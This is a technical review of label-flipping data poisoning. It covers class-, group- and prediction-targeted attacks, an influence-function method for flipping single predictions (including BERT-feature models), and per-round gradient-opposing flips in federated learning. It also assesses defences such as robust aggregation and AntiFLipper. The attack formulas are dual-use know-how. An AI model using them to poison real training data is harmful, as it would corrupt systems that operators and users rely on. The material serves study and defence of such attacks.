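Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, call an attack targeted if it raises the error on particular classes. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) uses the word only for attacks that make a model misclassify specific data points. Khan and Abusaqer use it for backdoors, which cause errors only when a trigger appears in the input. For El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, a targeted attacker steers the model towards a chosen set of parameters.

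These definitions conflict when people apply them to the same attack. *Partner in Crime* (2024) lists the attack by Tolpegin and colleagues as untargeted. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) defines "semi-targeted" poisoning as making a model mistake one chosen class for another, but calls its own example a targeted attack. Naming what the attacker wants to damage is clearer. An untargeted attack aims to raise overall error, a class-targeted attack to raise error on one class, and a prediction-targeted attack to change the prediction for one chosen input.

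Some attacks, including Zhao and colleagues' gradient attack, try to push the classifier toward parameters the attacker has chosen. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that an attacker can use this method for both untargeted and narrower attacks.

"Targeted" can also suggest that the attacker chose the examples carefully, which is a separate matter. ALFA is untargeted even though its flips are carefully chosen, and an attacker who relabels randomly chosen trucks as cars is still making a class-targeted attack.

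### Relabelling one class as another

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) used about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% (about 260) were trucks. Dahme relabelled some of the training trucks as cars, trained a small neural network three times at each setting, and counted how many test trucks the network classified as cars.

| Labels flipped | Overall accuracy | Trucks called cars | 95% interval |
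|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | About 0% | Not given |
| 48 (0.5%) | 87.6% | 95.7% | 88.4–100% |
| 96 (1%) | 87.4% | 94.9% | 83.8–100% |
| 192 (2%) | 86.4% | 95.7% | 92.0–99.4% |

The 48 flipped labels were 0.5% of the labels for all the recordings. About 182 of the trucks (70%) were in the training set. If Dahme split the other classes the same way, the flips changed about 0.7% of all training labels. They changed about 26% of the labels on the training trucks.

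Dahme doesn't say how many trucks were in the test set, but all three intervals are consistent with 39. If there were 39, the three runs with 48 flips would have classified 36, 38 and 38 of them as cars. The interval covers only differences between runs, and testing on a different 39 trucks would add uncertainty. For a single run that classifies 37 of 39 trucks as cars, the usual 95% interval is about 83% to 99%. Even with this uncertainty, the attacked network classified most trucks as cars.

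Overall accuracy can hide such a failure because each class counts only in proportion to its size. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the test set and the model gets a share $R_k$ of that class right (its recall), then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k \pi_k R_k .$$

If an attack lowers the recall of class $s$ from $R_s$ to $R_s'$ and doesn't change the recall of the other classes, accuracy falls by $\pi_s(R_s - R_s')$, where $\pi_s$ is the class's share of the data. This drop can't exceed $\pi_s$, so misclassifying every example of a class that makes up 3% of the data lowers accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

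By this formula, a network that recognised every truck before the attack should have lost about 2.6 points of accuracy, but the actual network lost none. Perhaps improvements on other classes offset the loss, though it seems more likely that the network recognised few trucks in the first place. The clean network scored only 3.2 points above the 84.4% it would have got by always answering "car". Dahme doesn't report its recall on trucks. If the network was already misclassifying most trucks, for example as buses, the attack mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, and 95.7% overstates the harm.

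Two other results add to the doubt. The last row lists 192 flipped trucks, more than the training set contained. When Dahme also stamped a patch on the relabelled recordings' spectrograms (images of the sound) to create a backdoor, the network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the patch.

Dahme goes too far in calling accuracy monitoring "provably insufficient" against attacks on rare classes. If the test set held 15% of the recordings, as the count of 39 trucks suggests, a 2.6-point fall in accuracy would be about three standard errors. With 10,000 test recordings, it would be about eight. The classifier could stop recognising a class that makes up 0.1% of the data without a noticeable fall in accuracy, but an operator who checks recall for each class would catch even that, given enough correctly labelled examples.

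The paper includes no untargeted attack for comparison, but flipping 48 training labels at random would relabel only one truck on average, so it would presumably have had little effect on truck recognition.

Tolpegin and colleagues provide better evidence, because they report recall before and after the attack. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train a model on their own data and a server averages the results. They divided CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten equal classes) among 50 participants. Malicious participants relabelled all their images of one class as another, such as dogs as cats. Each class is a tenth of the data, so if 10% of participants are malicious, they flip 1% of all labels.

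| Malicious participants | Share of all labels flipped | Fall in dog recall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 2% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 3% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 4% | 69.2 |

With 40% malicious participants, the model recognised no dogs at all, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs were a tenth of the data, so the 69.2-point loss in dog recall would by itself have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Better cat recall probably made up the other 3 points, since a model that labels every dog as a cat also stops labelling cats as dogs. In a separate set of runs with 10% malicious participants, dog recall fell by 6.1 points and cat recall rose by 3.0, while the recall of the other eight classes changed by 0.17 points in total. When an attack targets a pair of similar classes, overall accuracy therefore understates the damage to one class because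 recall of the other improves.

The model stopped recognising dogs even though 60% of the dog images still had the right label. A model that could tell dogs from cats perfectly would have followed that majority and still predicted "dog", but this one recognised only about 69% of dogs before the attack. Where the two classes look alike, the correctly labelled cats also push the model towards predicting "cat". After the attack, the whole training set had 7,000 images labelled "cat" and 3,000 labelled "dog".

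It isn't obvious which pair of classes an attacker should choose. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes attackers who relabel a class as its nearest neighbour in feature space, on the theory that similar classes are easier to confuse. Tolpegin and colleagues found no such rule. Their clean model mistook airplanes for birds 16 times and dogs for cats 200 times, yet relabelling airplanes as birds often did more harm than relabelling dogs as cats. Small attacks may also achieve little. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites a study in which mislabelled data had little effect in federated settings, because averaging can dilute it.

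Sameera and colleagues later compared recall on the attacked class with the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right). They tested several defences with up to 25% of participants malicious. On one set of network traffic, a model with a standard defence called Krum had an F1 score of 0.975 but recognised only 54% of the attacked class. On a second set, four standard defences all left recall on that class below 0.3%, and their F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.72 were clearly lower than the 0.88 achieved by the team's own defence. These results show that a model can have a high F1 score while missing much of one class. They don't show how much of that failure the attack caused, because the team reports neither an undefended model nor the class's recall without an attack.

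Khan and Abusaqer tested untargeted random flips and concluded that the damage, by contrast, was spread across the classes. When they flipped 20% of the MNIST labels, logistic regression's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, fell by 7.16 points, almost exactly as much as its accuracy. This supports their conclusion, because macro-F1 can fall further than accuracy when the damage is concentrated in one class. If a perfect ten-class model started mistaking one whole class for another, it would lose 10 points of accuracy but 13.3 of macro-F1. The gap is much wider for rare classes. If trucks were rare, a six-class vehicle model that misclassified every truck could lose about 17 points of macro-F1 but little accuracy.

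### Groups within a class

An attacker may target a group that has no label of its own, such as harmless comments that mention a particular religion. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) places such attacks between untargeted attacks and attacks on chosen inputs. Its theoretical argument resembles Diochnos's example. If a learner treats each group separately, flipping just over half of a group's labels is enough for the attack to succeed.

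Real models don't always treat groups separately. Gupta and colleagues flipped two thirds of the labels in various groups of CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not. In a group of 314 comments, a very small language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. In the smallest groups, the models lost only 4 points on average. The models apparently classified those comments by how they resembled the rest of the data, where the labels were still correct. Logistic regression behaved similarly on artificial data, and its decision boundary hardly moved.

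So the model may have to be flexible for a few changed labels to damage its predictions on a small group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses "label flipping" to mean adding new, wrongly labelled examples of the group while leaving the existing ones unchanged. The attacker can then add more wrong labels than the group has correct ones, so budgets from these experiments aren't interchangeable with budgets from experiments that change existing labels.

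### Changing one prediction

An attacker who wants to change one prediction needs to find the training examples that most influence it. Retraining the model for every candidate would be slow, but an influence function can estimate the effect of each flip from a single trained model. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) did this for logistic regression in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*.

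Training stops where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Relabelling example $i$ disturbs this balance, and the parameters $w$ have to move until the gradient is zero again. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. With $N$ training examples, the movement is therefore about

$$\Delta w \approx -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_i,$$

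where $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss under the new label minus the gradient under the old one. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, and following it literally would pick flips that strengthen the prediction.)

For logistic regression with classes 0 and 1, $g_i$ is simply $x_i$ when the label changes from 1 to 0, and $-x_i$ when it changes from 0 to 1. Relabelling a class 1 example as class 0 thus lowers the score of a test input $x_t$ by about

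$$\frac{1}{N}\, x_t^{\top} H^{-1} x_i .$$

To overturn a prediction of class 1, the attacker mostly relabels class 1 training examples that score high on a measure of similarity to the input.

The algorithm estimates how much each flip would change the predicted probability, sorts the flips by that amount, and adds up the effects until the total crosses the decision threshold. It took between 19 and 300 milliseconds per test input. Finding 67 flips among 21,120 examples by greedy retraining would require training the model about 1.4 million times.

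Yang and colleagues then relabelled the chosen examples and retrained the model to check whether the prediction changed. Where the table has two figures, the first is for models that used word counts as features and the second is for models that used features from the language model BERT.

| Data | Training examples | Test inputs with a set found | Test inputs whose prediction changed | Average set |
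|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 61% | 49% | 67 (0.3%) |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 100%, 100% | 72%, 73% | 138.5 (2.0%) |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 77%, 76% | 40%, 39% | Not given |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 99%, 99% | 87%, 86% | 49.3 (0.5%) |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 100%, 100% | 75%, 68% | Not given |

The method flipped the prediction for 39% to 87% of test inputs, and for film reviews the sets of relabelled examples averaged 2.0% of the training data. These results don't support the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples "can always flip a prediction". Elsewhere, the paper says that fewer than 2% is "usually" enough, which is closer to the results but doesn't hold for the essays.

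These failures don't show that the other predictions were safe. If the threshold is 0.5, relabelling the entire training set reverses the sign of $w$ and changes every prediction, so a sufficient set always exists. The algorithm misses some because it assumes the probability changes at a constant rate. Lowering a probability from 0.95 to 0.5 requires the score to fall by 2.94, but the straight-line estimate requires a fall of 9.5. The algorithm therefore selects more than three times as many flips as necessary, or never reaches the threshold.

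The estimate can also give too few flips. As the flips make the model less certain about its training examples, $H$ grows, and further flips move the parameters less than the estimate assumes. This may be why many of the sets failed after retraining. Even when a set succeeds, its size is only an upper limit on the number of flips an attacker needs.

Yang and colleagues found that flipping only a few training labels could overturn even some confident predictions. When they added random label noise to the training data, at rates up to 30%, accuracy hardly fell, but clearly fewer labels had to be flipped to change a prediction. Existing label errors can therefore make a model easier to attack while its accuracy looks normal.

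Relabelling requires changing far fewer examples than deletion does. The better of two deletion methods needed 440 examples on the loan data, 637 on the reviews and 412 on the hate speech. The formula shows why. If the model gives an example's correct class a probability of 0.9, deleting the example changes the gradient by $0.1x_i$, while relabelling it changes the gradient by $x_i$. Occasionally, though, deleting one example is enough. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, reversed the model's prediction for one film review by removing a single training review that also mentioned sex and drugs.

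Both papers present the technique as a way for people to contest automated decisions, by finding the training examples responsible and checking whether their labels are right. It can also help an operator look for tampering. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) ranked MNIST training images by their influence on the model's mistakes. At one cut-off, this ranking flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the others.

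### What each goal costs the attacker

| Goal | Flips used in experiments | Largest direct cost in overall accuracy | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | About 20% of labels to bring SVMs close to 50% error | All of the damage | For optimised flips, the training data and usually the model |
| One class | 4% of labels to lose all dogs; 0.5% to send most trucks to "car" | The class's share of the data | Which examples belong to the class |
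| One group | Two thirds of the group's labels, with mixed results | The group's share of the data | Which examples belong to the group |
| One prediction | On average 49 to 139 labels, or 0.3% to 2.0% | One answer, plus any that change with it | The training data, the model and the input |

Class-targeted attacks need the least knowledge of any non-random attack in the table. In Tolpegin and colleagues' study, the attacking participants knew nothing about the model and saw only their own data. Prediction-targeted attacks need the most knowledge, because the attacker has to work out which labels affect the prediction for one input.

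An attacker can damage one class with fewer flips than overall accuracy requires, mainly because fewer predictions have to change. Against Diochnos's majority-vote learner, the share of labels flipped has to be just over half the error rate the attacker wants. Misclassifying a whole class that makes up 3% of the data therefore takes just over 1.5% of the labels, while an overall error of 50% takes just over 25%. If a single prediction depends on 20 similar examples out of 10,000, flipping 11 labels, or 0.11% of the total, will change it.

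An attack on one class can succeed with fewer flips even if each flip causes no more errors than in an attack on overall accuracy, because it needs fewer errors in total. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, participants flipped 4% of the labels and lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points, about one point for each 1% flipped. On the artificial data, ALFA lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.8 points for each 1% flipped. The flips in a class-targeted attack also all push the classifier in the same direction, whereas the effects of random flips in two balanced classes largely cancel out.

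A narrow goal doesn't always take fewer malicious examples than a broad one, because the data and the model can matter more than the breadth of the goal. Suya and colleagues attacked SVMs by adding examples with any features and labels they liked, which is more freedom than a label-flipping attacker has. To make an SVM wrong about nearly everyone in one low-income group, they added examples equal to 12% to 14% of the original training set. On a dataset of dog and fish images, adding 9% raised the overall error from 1.5% to 28%.

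When two classes are equally common, an attack on one class also damages overall accuracy. Making a model mistake all of one class for the other raises its overall error to 50%, the same as guessing, and anyone monitoring accuracy will notice. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled only malicious network traffic as benign and treated this as an attack on overall accuracy, although it looks like an attack on one class. When one class is rare, as spam was in the earlier example of a filter that lets everything through, an attacker can make the model misclassify that whole class with little effect on overall accuracy.

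A prediction-targeted attack can similarly become a class-targeted one. If the chosen input is typical of its class, the flips that change its prediction will also change the predictions for many similar inputs. It is easier to change the prediction for an unusual input alone, provided the model is flexible enough to treat that input differently from its neighbours.

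## Choosing new flips at every training round

In ALFA, greedy retraining and the other attacks on SVMs, the attacker chooses one set of flips before training starts. But many models learn in thousands of small steps, and an attacker who can watch the model as it learns can flip different labels at each step. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed such an attack.

### Training in rounds

Gradient descent starts from arbitrary parameters $\theta$. In each round, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient $g$ of their average loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

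$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t ,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The gradient of an average loss is the average of the individual gradients, so many contributors can share the work of training. Each computes a gradient on its own examples, and a server averages the gradients and updates the model. Federated learning uses this to train on data that participants don't want to hand over. In its standard method, FedAvg, each participant takes several training steps alone and the server averages the resulting models. In both cases, the server never receives an example together with its label, so it can't find false labels by inspecting the data.

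### The most harmful flips in one round

Let $g$ be the gradient on the correct labels and $\tilde g$ the gradient after the attacker's flips. For a small step along $\tilde g$, the loss on the correct labels falls by about $\eta\,\langle g, \tilde g\rangle$. The attacker therefore wants this inner product to be as small as possible. If it is negative, the step makes the model worse. (This is not quite the same as turning the gradient as far as possible, because a long gradient at 100 degrees to the honest one can do more harm than a short one at 180.)

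El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi solve this problem for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. Each class $c$ has its own weight vector, and the model turns the classes' scores for an input $x$ into probabilities $p_c$. An example with label $y$ adds $(p_c - 1)x$ to the gradient for class $c$ if $c = y$, and $p_c x$ otherwise. Writing $g_c$ for the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $c$, the example's contribution to the inner product is

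$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_c p_c\, g_c\cdot x \;-\; g_y\cdot x\Big),$$

where $N$ is the size of the batch. The probabilities depend on the current model and not on the label, so only the last term changes when the attacker relabels the example. The best false label is the class with the largest $g_c\cdot x$, and the gain from using it is

$$\Gamma = \max_c\, g_c\cdot x \;-\; g_y\cdot x .$$

The attacker computes this gain for every example within reach and flips the labels with the largest gains until the budget runs out.

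Suppose that $g_c\cdot x$ is −0.4 for the true class and 0.1 and 0.3 for two others. The attacker picks the third class and gains $0.3-(-0.4)=0.7$, which lowers the inner product by about 0.011 in a batch of 64. An honest step would raise the true class's score for this example by $0.4\eta$ and lower the other two by $0.1\eta$ and $0.3\eta$, so the attacker picks the class whose score honest training would lower most.

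This selection is optimal for one round under plain averaging. The model doesn't retrain within the round, so the gain from each flip doesn't depend on the others, and the gains add up. Sorting the flips by gain therefore finds the best set, as it did for the SVM whose training weights didn't depend on the labels.

The guarantee doesn't hold over a whole run, because each round's flips change the model and therefore the gains available in every later round. A flip with a small gain now might change the model so that later flips do much more harm, and an attacker who looks only one round ahead will miss it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi acknowledge this and list the search for a globally best attack as future work. They also tried the rule on a small neural network, where the theorem doesn't hold even for one round because the earlier layers also change during training.

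The same rule can steer a model towards parameters the attacker chooses, as Zhao and colleagues' attack does. The attacker replaces $g$ in the formula with the difference between the desired parameters and the current ones.

### Wider access or more flips

Write access $k$ and the local budget $b$ (the share of reachable labels the attacker may flip) now apply to each batch. Their product $\rho = kb$ therefore caps the flip rate in each round. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied $k$ and $b$ separately on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. At the same $\rho$, wider access often did more harm than a larger local budget. When $k$ was small, raising $b$ made little difference.

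They attribute this to wider access giving the attacker more labels to choose from. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples, and the gains from flipping their labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker who can reach 100 examples and flips them all gains an average of 0.5 per flip. One who can reach 500 and flips the best 100 averages 0.9. Reaching all 1,000 raises the average only to 0.95, so most of the benefit comes from reaching the first 500.

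If choice is the reason, spreading random flips across more participants shouldn't matter, and results from Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, fit that. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 by federated learning without any defence. The model reached 74.3% accuracy when 10% of participants flipped all their labels, and 73.6% when 40% of participants each flipped a random quarter of theirs. Both attacks flipped about 10% of the labels overall.

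Sloan's theorem, which covers attackers who can reach only a random minority of the examples, gives another reason why narrow access limits an attacker. Its guarantee doesn't apply to softmax regression, which isn't trained by counting errors, but an attacker with wide access should still benefit from concentrating flips in one part of the data.

### How much accuracy the attack costs

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, after scaling every image to the same length. They trained softmax regression and a two-layer network for 200 epochs (passes through the data), with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.001, and averaged the results of six runs. All contributors' data came from the same distribution. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random.

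The optimised flips generally lowered accuracy more than the random ones. This ranking is better supported than the size of any particular loss, because the 2026 revision plots its accuracies but doesn't tabulate them. In the abstract of their May 2025 version, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi reported that flipping 0.1% of labels at each step reduced accuracy by 6%, and that some models did worse than random guessing with up to 25% flipped. The revised abstract omits both figures and mentions only "substantial accuracy degradation".

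A budget that applies to each round is also more generous than it sounds. In these experiments, the attacker gets a new random subset of the data each time. If each label has a 1% chance of a flip in every epoch, independently of the others, then over 200 epochs the share of labels flipped at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

At 0.1% per epoch, the share of labels flipped at least once during training is 18%. The real shares are probably lower, since the attack favours certain examples. Only 1% or 0.1% of labels are wrong at any one time, so the attack isn't equivalent to permanently flipping 87% or 18% of them. A 1% budget per round also differs from ALFA flipping 1% of the labels once. In a federated system where participants keep the same data throughout, the attacker could never flip more than a share $k$ of the labels.

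The comparison with random flips also doesn't separate the effect of re-choosing flips from the effect of choosing them carefully. That would require a third attack that chooses its flips carefully before training and then keeps them. And because the number of epochs is fixed, the results can't distinguish an attack that only slows learning from one that ruins the model. The inner product measures how much progress each step makes, so some of the lost accuracy might come back with longer training.

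The attacker needs to read the model's parameters in every round, which is realistic in federated learning because the server sends participants the current model. The attacker also needs the honest gradient, which is harder to get because it depends on everyone's data. If the data are all similar, though, the attacker can estimate this gradient from the examples they can access.

The assumption fits less well with El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's other scenarios, which involve compromised labelling tools, crowd workers and dishonest employees at data providers. Attackers in these positions can usually submit each label only once, before training, and can't revise it hundreds of times in response to the model.

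### Robust averaging and the plain mean

A single contributor can distort an average. If nine contributors send the value 1 for some parameter and a tenth sends −100, the mean is −9.1. According to *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (2026), which lists rules meant to prevent this, even one corrupted update can badly degrade the shared model. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter, would return 1 in this example, as would the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

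A label flipper can't send an arbitrary value such as −100, because the images stay the same and one example's gradient in softmax regression is at most twice the length of its feature vector, whatever its label. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's tests, the attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, so a defence that shortens unusually long gradients would hardly affect them. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* notes that gradient attacks and data poisoning are provably equivalent in convex problems, but there the poisoner can add data points, which gives more freedom than only changing labels.

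Robust rules can also do harm without any attack when contributors hold different data. Suppose each of ten contributors has images of one digit, and the model has a weight linking some pixel to the digit 3. The contributor with the 3s sends a gradient of −0.9 for that weight, and the others each send +0.02. The mean is −0.072, so averaging correctly raises the weight. The median is +0.02, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping one value at each end. Both rules lower the weight because they treat the only contributor with any 3s as an outlier.

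This is the main idea behind Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned contributors, $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned contributor's gradient and the honest average, and $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest contributor's gradient and that average. Peng and colleagues bound the average squared gradient that remains however long training lasts:

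| Rule | Remaining error, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2 A^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2 \xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ |
| No rule can guarantee less than | $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$ |

If contributors have similar data, $\xi$ is small and the trimmed mean has the better bound. When each contributor holds a single class, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, and the mean matches the lower limit for any $\delta$. Ignoring constants, the trimmed mean's bound is then 1.6 times the mean's at $\delta = 0.1$ and 25 times the mean's at $\delta = 0.4$. This gives the mean a better guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the trimmed mean does worse on any given dataset.

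Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten contributors, one of whom relabelled every digit $d$ as $9-d$. The table gives a two-layer network's accuracy on MNIST, first with no flips and then with all of that contributor's labels flipped. A lower $\beta$ means that the contributors' data differ more. FABA discards the gradients furthest from the average, and LFighter groups gradients into clusters and discards those that look poisoned.

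| $\beta$ | Mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% → 94.2% | 94.3% → 93.7% | 94.1% → 94.2% | 94.2% → 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% → 83.3% | 91.3% → 80.5% | 94.0% → 94.3% | 91.7% → 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.7% → 85.7% | 87.6% → 81.1% | 89.8% → 93.8% | 86.2% → 93.7% |
| 0.01 | 94.6% → 85.1% | 80.1% → 72.6% | 86.8% → 77.3% | 86.8% → 81.6% |

The paper's title overstates these results. With the most uneven data, the mean has the highest accuracy under the attack, but it loses 9.5 points, while the trimmed mean loses 7.5 and LFighter 5.2. The mean is still the most accurate because the other rules were already much less accurate before any labels were flipped. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.05$, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 8 to 11 points under the full attack. Both are even more accurate with the attack than without it, presumably because they always discard a contributor,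 and under attack they can discard one whose labels are all wrong.

No averaging rule could have prevented all of the damage in the last row. At that level of skew, one contributor may hold nearly all the images of some digit, and if those labels are false, the other contributors can't supply the correct ones. Misclassifying one digit out of ten lowers accuracy by about 10 points.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, by contrast, tested contributors with similar data, where robust rules should do well. Their attack still lowered accuracy under the median and the trimmed mean, although they had designed it for the plain mean. The damage approached that of Little-is-Enough, an attack in which malicious contributors send made-up gradients three standard deviations from the honest average. Peng and colleagues had found that when contributors' data were similar, most robust rules kept accuracy close to that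 of training without an attack, while the plain mean gave clearly lower accuracy in softmax regression.

Differences in the attacks probably explain this. Peng and colleagues poisoned one contributor in ten, mostly with a fixed relabelling pattern. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi chose flips to oppose the honest gradient and tested flip rates up to 45%. Their trimmed mean dropped only the top and bottom 10% of values, so it couldn't remove more than 10% of contributors if they all pushed the same way.

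Their contributors also had only 16 examples each per round, so honest gradients varied a lot by chance, which makes the median less accurate. If 40 of 100 values lie below all the honest ones, the median is about the tenth lowest of the 60 honest values, roughly one standard deviation below their average. This error grows as honest contributors disagree more, whether because of small samples or real differences in their data.

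The comparison with Little-is-Enough somewhat favors label flipping, because El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi matched the share of flipped labels, $kb$, to the share of malicious contributors. Unless $b$ is 1, the label flipper has access to a larger share of the data than $kb$. For example, an attacker with $k = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$ has access to 40% of the data but is compared with a gradient attacker who controls 20% of contributors.

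Peng and colleagues also tried choosing new flips in each round, by giving every example the label with the lowest probability under the current model. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data, this attack made the trimmed mean clearly less accurate than the mean, FABA and LFighter, which all stayed close to their normal accuracy.

### Screening the contributors

A server can try to identify the attackers instead of changing how it averages. In AntiFLipper, a defence by Rahman and colleagues, each participant tests the current model on its own data and reports, for each label, the number of examples and the number of correct predictions. If a participant trains on false labels, the model's predictions will differ from many of them.

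Honest participants can also score low, so the server calculates what score to expect from each one. If the model classifies 90% of ships and 50% of cats correctly, a participant with 200 ships and 800 cats should report about 58%, and a report of 10% would be suspicious. The server also compares the direction of each participant's last-layer update with the median direction, which catches some attackers who falsify their reports. It lowers its trust in participants who do badly on either check and gives their models less weight. It excludes participants who are flagged six times, up to a limit of 40% of all participants.

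Rahman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, eight of whom swapped all their labels between paired classes. FLTrust, one of the rival defences, needs 100 correctly labelled examples at the server.

| Defence | Similar data | Moderate skew | Strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain mean) | 42.1% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Median | 62.9% | 57.9% | Not given |
| LFighter | 73.2% | 59.0% | 41.6% |
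| FLTrust | 63.1% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| AntiFLipper | 73.3% | 72.0% | 49.1% |

With similar or moderately skewed data, the plain mean is far behind. Under strong skew, it is slightly ahead of LFighter and FLTrust. Peng and colleagues found the same reversal, but this is weak support because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 12 points. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a similar result for skewed CIFAR-100 data, where label flips brought some robust rules close to the 1% accuracy of guessing. That paper's method, which learns how much weight to give each participant, achieved 42.3% accuracy with 10% of participants malicious and 37.5% with 40%.

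Under moderate skew, AntiFLipper found all eight attackers in every run, on average by round 15, and excluded no honest participants. It also excluded none of the 20 honest participants when the data were strongly skewed and nobody was attacking. In that setting, a version that used raw accuracy, without correcting for each participant's mix of classes, excluded 18.3 of the 20 on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%.

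Excluding attackers can lower accuracy. When attackers flipped a random quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper excluded them all, but accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 73.6% for plain averaging. Three-quarters of the excluded participants' labels were correct, and losing their data reduced accuracy more than the false labels did. Under strong skew with no attackers, AntiFLipper was about 3 points less accurate than plain averaging. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes a softer method, FLGT, which scales suspicious updates instead of excluding the participants.

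AntiFLipper fails when attackers falsify their reports and the data are strongly skewed. Under these conditions, it found 1 of 24 attackers over three runs, and its accuracy of 43.1% was no better than the plain mean's. An attacker who holds most of the examples of a class largely determines the accuracy the server expects for that class, and honest updates differ so much from one another that a malicious one doesn't stand out.

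Rahman and colleagues didn't test AntiFLipper against flips chosen anew each round to oppose the honest gradient. Its check on the direction of updates looks better suited to that attack than a check on their length, since the attack distorts direction. But an attacker who can reach many participants and flips only a few labels at each would leave most of every update honest, and might pass the check.

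## Neural networks and preference-trained language models

Most of the measurements so far come from linear classifiers, SVMs and forests. A neural network passes its input through layers of adjustable weights and can draw much more complex boundaries. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* directly compares a small neural network with an SVM on the Moon data. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and both models were trained on the same 500 points with the same furthest-first flips. The table gives the test error at the end of training.

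| Labels flipped | RBF SVM | Network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 15% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| 25% | 28.3% | 35.3% |

The network was no more robust to flipped labels than the SVM, and it did clearly worse at three of the five flip rates. But the network was tiny, and results on 500 two-dimensional points are a poor guide to how networks with millions of weights behave.

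### Memorising wrong labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks can fit randomly corrupted training labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) concludes from this that networks can't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones and are "highly susceptible to label flipping attacks". But a network that can't distinguish them isn't necessarily highly susceptible, because it can memorise a wrong label and still classify other inputs correctly.

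Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, gave a striking example. For each correctly labelled MNIST image they added 100 with random labels, and the network still got more than 90% of the test images right. If every digit was equally likely as a random label, about 10.9% of the labels on images of a given digit were correct, while each wrong digit had 9.9%. A lead of one percentage point was enough. The random labels pull the network in different directions and mostly cancel out, which leaves less useful signal in each batch, so training needs more data. (These wrong labels came on top of the correct ones. An attacker with a flip budget removes a correct label with every flip.)

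Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this result. Certain networks approach the lowest possible error as the data grow if random flips are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the flip rate is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, and the same formula gives the six sevenths for the seven malware families. The proof assumes that the network's estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones, and it does not give a guarantee for a training set of fixed size.

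Label flipping does substantial damage when the training set is fixed. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) trained a network with 20 million weights on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They flipped labels either at random or on the images where another model's loss had the steepest gradient.

| Flips | Final accuracy | Best accuracy during training | Wrong labels the network fitted |
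|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 93.8% | Not applicable |
| 10%, random | 87.8% | 88.8% | 60% |
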